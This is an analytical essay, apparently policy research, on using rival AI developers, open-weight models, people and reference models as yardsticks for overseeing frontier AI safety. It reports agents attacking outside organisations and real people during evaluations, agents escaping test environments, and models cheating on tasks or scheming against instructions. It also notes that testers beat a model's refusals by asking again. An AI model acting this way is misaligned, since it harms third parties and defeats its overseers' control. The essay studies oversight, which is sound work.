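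### Rivals as examiners

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. A rival is an attractive examiner because it has the expertise to find faults and no reason to hide them.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models for Anthropic. They checked whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users or try to preserve themselves, and whether they could evade oversight. Among other tools, they used a version of Claude to stage about 1,000 conversations and 250 longer ones. A second Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. They found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1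 were more likely to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's instructions over the user's | Claude slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards | Claude behind o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time; OpenAI's models answered more and made more errors |
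| Scheming against instructions | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Both companies admitted that the other's models were better at something, which makes the findings more believable than a marketing comparison. But neither claimed the comparison was exact. Anthropic's tools suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused them in about 6% of conversations. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in a test of hidden sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which did not preserve the models' private reasoning between turns. OpenAI had built some of its tests from prompts its own models had handled badly, so those tests were more likely to find weaknesses in OpenAI's models than in Anthropic's.

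The examiners could also see very little beyond the models' answers. They used the same public interface as paying customers, although each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other. Anthropic could not use tests that needed the models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work well with that model. The exercise did not cover unreleased models, and GPT-5 came out too late to be included. The public interface also doesn't show how a company trains its models or how many people it assigns to safety, so the exercise compared the companies' models but could not compare the effort behind them.

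OpenAI wrote that laboratories should continue to "hold each other accountable", but they do this only by consent. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their work because they take so much organising, and thought publishing test materials would be easier to do widely. A sole developer could also publish its materials, but outsiders would then be running tests written by the company under test.

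### Grades for safety practice

The best-known attempt to compare companies instead of models is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so it is not neutral, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. In July 2026 the panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence that included companies' answers to a survey.

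| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the index with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index uses the American university grading scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− is worth 2.7. Anthropic got a C+ and the other two got a C, with OpenAI missing a C+ by 0.02 points. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

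Letter grades, unlike Ofwat's upper quartile, do not guarantee that some company does well. The best company on existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival) got a D+, and worse performance by the others would not have raised its grade. The grades still depend on the reviewers' judgement of what deserves an A, and nobody has yet managed this risk well enough to serve as an example.

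The companies also do best at information sharing, which is the easiest thing for outsiders to check. They may be more open than careful, or reviewers may give credit for what they can see. A company may get a low grade for good work it keeps private, or a high grade for mediocre work it describes well.

Ranks can change quickly. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which graded eight companies in December 2025. By the following July, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute attributes this to real changes at the two companies. That may be right, but seven months is a short time for a company's safety work to change so much, and ORR's scores for railway routes fluctuated in a similar way.

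### Rules that refer to rivals

Some rules use other developers' models or conduct as the standard. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer can skip some independent testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant tests of dangerous capability, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make the new model riskier.

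The reference can be a rival's model, but only if the developer knows enough about how that model works and what safeguards it has. The Code assumes such knowledge only where the developer built the model itself or has full information about it. So a company will usually compare a new model with one of its own, which a sole developer could also do. Risk could then build up gradually. If each model were 1% riskier than the last and then served as the next reference, the tenth would be about 10% riskier than the original. The Code guards against this mainly by expecting a reference model to have passed a full assessment of its own.

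Another part of the Code raises standards by expecting developers' evaluations to be at least state of the art. When one company devises a better test, the others have to match it. If there were only one developer, its own evaluations would set the state of the art.

Developers' own safety policies refer to rivals more directly, mostly as a reason to do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards,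 and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. Suppose three equally capable models refuse 99%, 98% and 90% of dangerous requests. A criminal will use the third, so the first developer protects few people by staying at 99%, and it loses legitimate customers whose requests it refuses by mistake. If it relaxes to 91%, the world is hardly more dangerous. But the second developer can relax for the same reason, and then nobody is left to show that 99% is feasible, and the third developer no longer looks lax by comparison. If the rule had instead required every developer to match the best one, the other two would have had to raise their refusal rates to 99%.

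The argument also applies only to harms where one model can substitute for another. It fails for accidents, because one company's carelessness does not make another's any less harmful. If each of three developers has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9%. A developer that doubles its risk to 4% because its rivals are careless raises that chance to 7.8%.

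Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found weaker commitments to pause, or none, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is consistent with developers pulling one another's standards down, although commercial pressure or a change of mind could have moved all four independently. A sole developer would have no rivals to copy or to cite as an excuse for weaker commitments. Under a clause like Anthropic's, its lead would oblige it to pause, unless it pointed to a competitor abroad.

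### The incidents of summer 2026

Several organisations disclosed between July and September 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond what their testers intended:

- OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September.
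- AISI reported in August that agents in one of its own tests, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, had taken action against real people.
- Meta and Google also disclosed test incidents during this period.

One disclosure seems to have prompted others to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's and covered events up to three months old. AISI compared its incident to OpenAI's and searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Each organisation might have been investigating anyway, but one would expect comparison to help in this way, because a company that learns of a rival's failure knows what to search its own records for. A sole developer would have no rival to learn from, though it could still hear from its victims. Hugging Face, for example, reported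 the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The incidents also point to a shared weakness. AISI writes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that its own case was "one of several across the sector", though the circumstances differed. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. If several leading developers and a government tester were all running tests that could reach real people or systems, comparing them with one another in June would have shown nothing wrong. AISI would also have been a poor judge of the developers' tests, because its own had the same weakness.

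Counting disclosures would not give a fair ranking either. Suppose two developers each have ten such incidents in their records. If one searches all its records and reports ten, while the other searches a tenth of its records and reports one, the more careful company looks ten times worse. An overseer who doesn't know how thoroughly each company searched can't tell whether a low count reflects few incidents or a poor search.

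### Reputation and access instead of payment

Shleifer's rule would tie a firm's revenue to its rivals' results, but no such rule applies to AI developers. Google DeepMind does not receive less money for coming third in the safety index, and OpenAI pays no penalty for having models that cheat more often than Anthropic's. Instead, the comparisons affect developers' reputations and can inform developers' own decisions about who may use a model. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and sells a version with extra safeguards more widely.

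AI developers compete for customers, so comparisons can affect their income indirectly. This competition probably rewards capability more than safety, because customers benefit from a model that writes better software, while much of the benefit of containing a dangerous test goes to people who are not customers.

The comparisons also depend on the companies' cooperation, whereas Ofwat can demand the figures it needs. A government could make testing compulsory and tie a licence or a fine to the results. It would then face the same disputes as Ofwat over benchmarks and special circumstances, but with fewer companies to compare and tests that become too easy within months.

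## What a sole frontier AI developer could be compared with

Testers can now compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with one another, but they couldn't if one organisation took over all three companies' work. Centralising AI development in this way has some official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work.

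### Racing and scrutiny

People who favour a single project expect it to stop developers from neglecting safety to stay ahead of one another, at least to some extent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this kind of racing. Each lab chooses how much computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the potential gains of all of them. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning and counts only its own share of the extra danger, so every lab goes too fast. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 75.0% when the labs race and 4.1% when they coordinate. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety still leaves a risk of 53.6% if they race.

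These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They support coordination but not necessarily a merger, since separate labs could coordinate under a common rule. Because the model holds safety effort fixed, it cannot show whether a developer without peers would make less effort, as regulated monopolies tend to.

Another advantage of a single project, Hastings-Woodhouse argues, is that it could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing development without the risk of a less careful rival overtaking it. Similarly, Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if one company refuses to sell a harmful product, a competitor may sell it instead. He considers this a possible argument for having one or very few leading companies, but doesn't choose between the two. A single project could also pool safety researchers who now work for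 rival companies and cannot share everything they know.

Hadshar and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have a reason to make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single project would reduce racing by much, since regulation could restrain several projects and China might speed up in response to a merger. Their best guess is that centralising would be harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, but they consider the question very uncertain.

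A rival is useful to an overseer even if it never exposes anything, because its results show what was possible. Both sides of the dispute give little attention to this.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that rising training costs need not leave only one firm, because two firms can split the revenue and both cover their costs if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. A government may therefore be more likely than the market to create a sole developer. If so, it could decide at the same time which comparisons to keep.

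### Safeguards within one project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes seven safety features in case the US government does:

- Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability.
- Any technical employee can halt a training run, though prolonging the halt takes more senior approval.
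- A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether a model may move to its next stage. The developers must first present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.
- Auditors inside the project look for weaknesses in its safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division follows foreign progress and prepares for crises.
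- A research team develops ways to verify international agreements.
- The board limits how far the project may use AI to speed up its own research.

These measures would probably work well against managers who ignore warnings. They would help less with managers who are slow or mistaken without knowing it, because the board and the auditors would be judging work that nobody else had done. The geopolitics division comes closest to providing comparisons, but its purpose is diplomatic. Independent judges would also be scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project may have taken on most of the labs' staff, and suggests finding board members in organisations outside the labs.

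### What makes a comparator useful

No published work seems to have applied yardstick competition to AI developers, so the rest of this argument extrapolates from water companies, railways and rockets. Experience in those industries suggests three questions about any possible comparator. Does it face the same conditions as the developer, so that comparing them removes the effects of shocks common to both? Can the developer influence it, as Network Rail could by reorganising its routes? Does it measure cost, time, capability or safety?

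### The developer's earlier models

An overseer can always test a developer's new model against the previous one. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that its targets rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models do. But OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that Astra breaks security and safety rules less readily overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

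Both findings could be right. AISI looked at one kind of attack and OpenAI at violations in general, and total violations can fall while one dangerous kind rises. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. When a developer can be compared only with its own past, whether it seems to be improving can depend on who chose the test, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose it.

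Astra is also more capable than the older models, so it may be able to carry out attacks that they couldn't. The higher rate is worrying whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took less care.

AISI's cheating rates, reported by The Decoder, show how a second developer's models can help an overseer judge the first's. The rates for the three OpenAI models are close enough for chance to explain the differences, so an overseer who had seen only those models might reasonably conclude that such models cheat about 13% of the time and that OpenAI could do little about it. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is about 2.5 standard errors below GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes that conclusion harder to believe. Mythos Preview was among the most capable models at these tasks, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain its lower rate.

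The developer also has some control over this comparison. It may withdraw old models unless the overseer keeps copies, and the ratchet effect gives it a reason to improve slowly.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an overseer can test one without its maker's permission. ORR did not have this freedom with foreign railways because it needed data that Network Rail could not pass on. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

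In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. By this test, the average lag was four months. Requiring the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher would lengthen the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

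AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* report similar or somewhat longer lags for particular skills.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
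| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

Epoch thinks its May estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, adds that these comparisons are incomplete because they run models in simple standard software instead of the products the models are trained to work with.

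A comparison that comes several months late is still useful if the problem depends on how skilled the agents are and not on the date. For example, a sole developer's agents might keep escaping from their test environments, and the developer might say that this is hard to prevent in agents so skilled. Six months later, another company's model reaches the same skill level. If its agents escape just as often, the explanation becomes more plausible. If they rarely escape, the overseer can ask the first developer why its agents escaped so much more often.

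Open-weight models are much less useful as a comparison for safety. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. The maker of an open-weight model cannot monitor or ban people who run it on their own computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* draws the same contrast. A sole developer could therefore outdo every open-weight model on safety without much effort. Published weights also don't show how many people worked on safety or how long a fix took.

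### Whether the lag would survive a ban on rivals

A government that created a sole developer might also ban rival projects or deny them resources. In Bostrom's example of a single leading company, rules restrict competitors' access to advanced chips. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government could claim so much computing capacity for its project that nobody else in the country could train a frontier model, although the legal basis for this is contested.

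An American ban would not directly stop Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, the Chinese companies behind several leading open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two of these companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue. But a ban might make it harder for these companies to keep up. Followers can stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They have a strong reason to use it because they have far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

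A sole developer would make distillation harder if it sold less access to its models, as Forethought expects a single project to do. If followers depend on distillation, they would then fall further behind, so the developer could influence this comparator without contacting its makers. Distillation also makes the comparison less independent, because a model trained on the developer's outputs may copy its faults. If both models failed in the same way, an overseer could mistake a copied fault for a difficulty that every developer faces.

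An international ban would have a larger effect, because the models used for comparison would stop improving while the sole developer's kept improving. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points on Epoch's index, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, open-weight models that started 8 points behind would be about 20 points behind after a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5. They would still be useful for checking that a test worked, but none of the sole developer's new problems would have arisen in them.

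The four-month lag therefore reflects a world where several frontier developers compete and followers can buy and study their products. It is poor evidence of what would remain without those competing developers.

### People, parallel teams and a reference model

AISI already uses people as a yardstick. It grades its short cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from a general technical background to more than ten years in security. A developer cannot influence how long these tasks take people, and the comparison helps measure capability.

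To judge safety, an overseer could compare how often the developer's AI agents cause serious incidents with how often human employees with the same access would. But people work more slowly than agents and in much smaller numbers, and they mostly make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws. Human error rates also stay the same when AI becomes harder to control, so this comparison doesn't filter out shocks that would affect any AI developer.

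Parallel teams inside the project would work under nearly all the same conditions. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody yet knows which will succeed. But teams working on different problems are like Ford's specialised departments, and comparing their results would reveal little about each team's effort. Two teams could serve as comparators only if they worked separately on the same problem. Even then, they would share a chief executive, who could move staff between them or merge them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests allowing mergers when one direction looks especially promising, which makes sense for research but would end the comparison.

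An overseer could also have its engineers try out safety measures on a reference model of its own. It might use an open-weight model or an old model from the developer. The EU Code's "safe reference model" is different, because the developer chooses it. Once the overseer has the weights, the developer cannot interfere. The overseer would learn from experience how much work a safety measure takes, which it cannot learn by testing someone else's finished model. But a measure that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the overseer would need engineers good enough to work for the developer.

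### Limits from other hazardous industries

An absolute limit can be applied without comparing firms, because it stays the same however well or badly they perform. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor designs show an expected frequency of less than one large-scale core meltdown per 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors exactly at this limit would expect one such meltdown a century.

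Engineers estimate such a frequency by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, since they cannot wait for meltdowns to check it. They know many of these rates from experience at other plants. Measuring against even this absolute standard therefore depends on comparators, much as Chile's hypothetical electricity company relied on the known price of parts. AI has no similar stock of failure rates. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's board to set acceptable levels of risk, but concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that the project will probably have to pause at times.

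### Three incidents per million runs

An invented case shows how much an overseer could learn from these sources of evidence. Over three months, a sole developer's agents complete 10 million runs. The developer reports 30 serious incidents in which an agent broke into an outside computer, or three per million runs. It says halving the rate would take nine months.

Because of chance, a count of 30 incidents in 10 million runs is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 2.0 to 4.3 per million. If the developer later halved the rate, another 10 million runs would produce about 15 incidents, and the fall from 30 would be about 2.2 times its standard error. With only a million runs in each period, there would be about three incidents before the fix and one or two after it, too few to tell whether it had worked.

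The overseer could not easily use its own tests to check the developer's incident rate of three per million in ordinary use. If it ran the agents 10,000 times under the same conditions, it would have a 97% chance of seeing no incident. It could provoke more incidents by loosening the conditions. AISI, according to its *Incident Report*, tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. But a rate from such tests would not be comparable with the developer's, so the overseer would depend on the developer's logs for the rate in ordinary use.

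A cheap open-weight model is easier to study on this scale. AISI put the cost of a long cyber test at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, so a million runs would cost about $1.2 million or $46 million, respectively.

The table gives an invented finding for each candidate and what the overseer could infer from it.

| Candidate | Finding | About the rate | About the nine months |
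|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 4 per million; the last halving took six months | Modest improvement, perhaps on harder tasks | Slower than last time, perhaps because the easy fixes are used up |
| Open-weight model | 12 per million | Better than a comparator with weak safeguards | Nothing, unless its maker reveals how long similar fixes took |
| Human staff | 10 per million similar tasks | Fewer incidents per task, but agents do far more tasks | Nothing |
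| Second team in the project | Expects to need five months | Little, because both teams work on the same product | Four months need explaining |
| Overseer's reference model | Six weeks' work halves its failures | The fix can work, at least on a smaller model | The engineering may be quick, but scaling up and testing could take longer |
| Absolute limit | 1 per million | Three times too high | Nothing |

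It matters whether the fix needs nine months. If the rate stays at three per million until the fix is ready, the overseer should expect 90 incidents in that time. If the developer finished the fix in three months instead, the overseer should expect 30 incidents in the first quarter and 15 in each of the next two, or 60 in all.

The second team's estimate is the most useful evidence on this point, because that team faces the same technical problem. But both teams may have to wait for the same computers or the same manager's approval. If both had said nine months, the overseer could not have known whether the problem was hard, the organisation was slow, or the teams had agreed on their answer.

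The overseer could also check the developer's past forecasts against its results. If the developer predicted eight months for the last halving and took six, the overseer might scale a new forecast of nine months down to about seven. This would probably work only once or twice, since a developer that noticed the adjustment could ask for more time.

With all six findings, the overseer would know that the rate is too high and would have reason to doubt the nine-month figure. It still would not know how many incidents the developer had missed, how long a separate organisation with the same models and resources would have needed, or whether such an organisation would have had the problem at all.

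### Designs that keep some comparison

A government that wanted a single project could require that project to give two teams the same safety problem and to show the overseer both teams' plans before management reconciled them. The main drawback is duplicated work. If safety fixes took up 10% of the budget, duplicating all of them would raise total spending by 10%, and duplicating only the most disputed ones would cost less. More people would also need access to sensitive models, which would make theft easier. Forethought notes that teams inside a single project may race each other, so rewarding speed alone would be unwise. The overseer could wait and judge each team partly by how well its fix held up.

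Another design centralises only the base models, the general-purpose systems produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. In Forethought's version, the project does this training and the safety testing, then shares models close to the best available with several private companies, which adapt them and sell access. If three companies built on the same base model and had incident rates of six, three and two per million, the overseer could rule out the base model as the reason for the differences and ask the first company what it was doing wrong.

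However, comparing the three companies would not reveal a flaw in the base model, because all of them would share it. There would also be nothing to compare with the central project's own work, including its initial training and its protection against theft. Giving several companies the weights would create more places to steal them from. The project could keep the weights and let companies adapt the models remotely, but the companies would then have less freedom to try different safety measures. They would still compete and might rush products out, though none could start a race to train a larger base model. Forethought also warns that a government could abandon such arrangements more easily, because they would be a matter of policy and not of competitive survival.

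Under a related proposal from Forethought, a leading developer that still has some rivals would have to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). This would limit how far the rivals could fall behind, even if they couldn't distil the leader's models, and so make them more useful to an overseer. But it would also give powerful models to more organisations, each of which might misuse them or fail to protect them.

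A government could also have several outside assessors examine the same developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a market in which private bodies compete to oversee AI developers. It acknowledges that much of their expertise would come from the industry and that their staff might have a financial stake in the companies they judge. Its possible remedies include making staff sell those stakes, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards and capping the share of staff with an industry background. These conflicts would be worse with a sole developer, because it would be every assessor's only customer and could drop any assessor that was strict, so the government would do better to choose and pay the assessors itself.

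Two assessors who search the same records separately can estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose that in the invented case one assessor finds 40 serious incidents and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's incidents, so its 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. The developer reported 30, so the true rate would be six per million instead of three. The method assumes that the assessors work independently and that all incidents are equally easy to find. If some are hard for anyone to spot, the true total is higher.

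This is cheaper than a second developer and creates no race, but it gives more outsiders access to sensitive records. It would help the overseer understand what happened, but not determine whether a different developer would have avoided it.

### Whether absolute standards could replace peers

A supporter of a single project could reply that the overseer doesn't need to know whether nine months is reasonable. The overseer can limit the developer to ten serious incidents a quarter, which is one per million at the current 10 million runs. The developer now has three per million, so it would have to cut its runs to about 3.3 million a quarter until it fixed the problem. Losing two-thirds of its business would give it a strong reason to hurry, however hard the fix was. A price cap also makes a firm bear the cost of its own delay.

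This reply works well for harms that society would refuse to accept even if nobody could prevent them. An overseer that considers a risk intolerable can forbid the activity without knowing whether a better developer could have made it safe.

The limit for lesser harms is hard to choose. If no organisation could get below two incidents per million, a limit of one per million would shut down much of a useful service indefinitely. If a good developer could reach 0.2, the same limit would let a mediocre developer stop at one. With several developers, the overseer could look at what the best of them achieve. A sole developer would also be in a strong position to ask for an exemption if hospitals or the armed forces had come to depend on its agents, as a town depends on its only water company.

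The overseer could not count incidents for catastrophes that have never happened. It would have to compare an estimate of the risk with the limit, and most of the people able to check that estimate might work for the developer.
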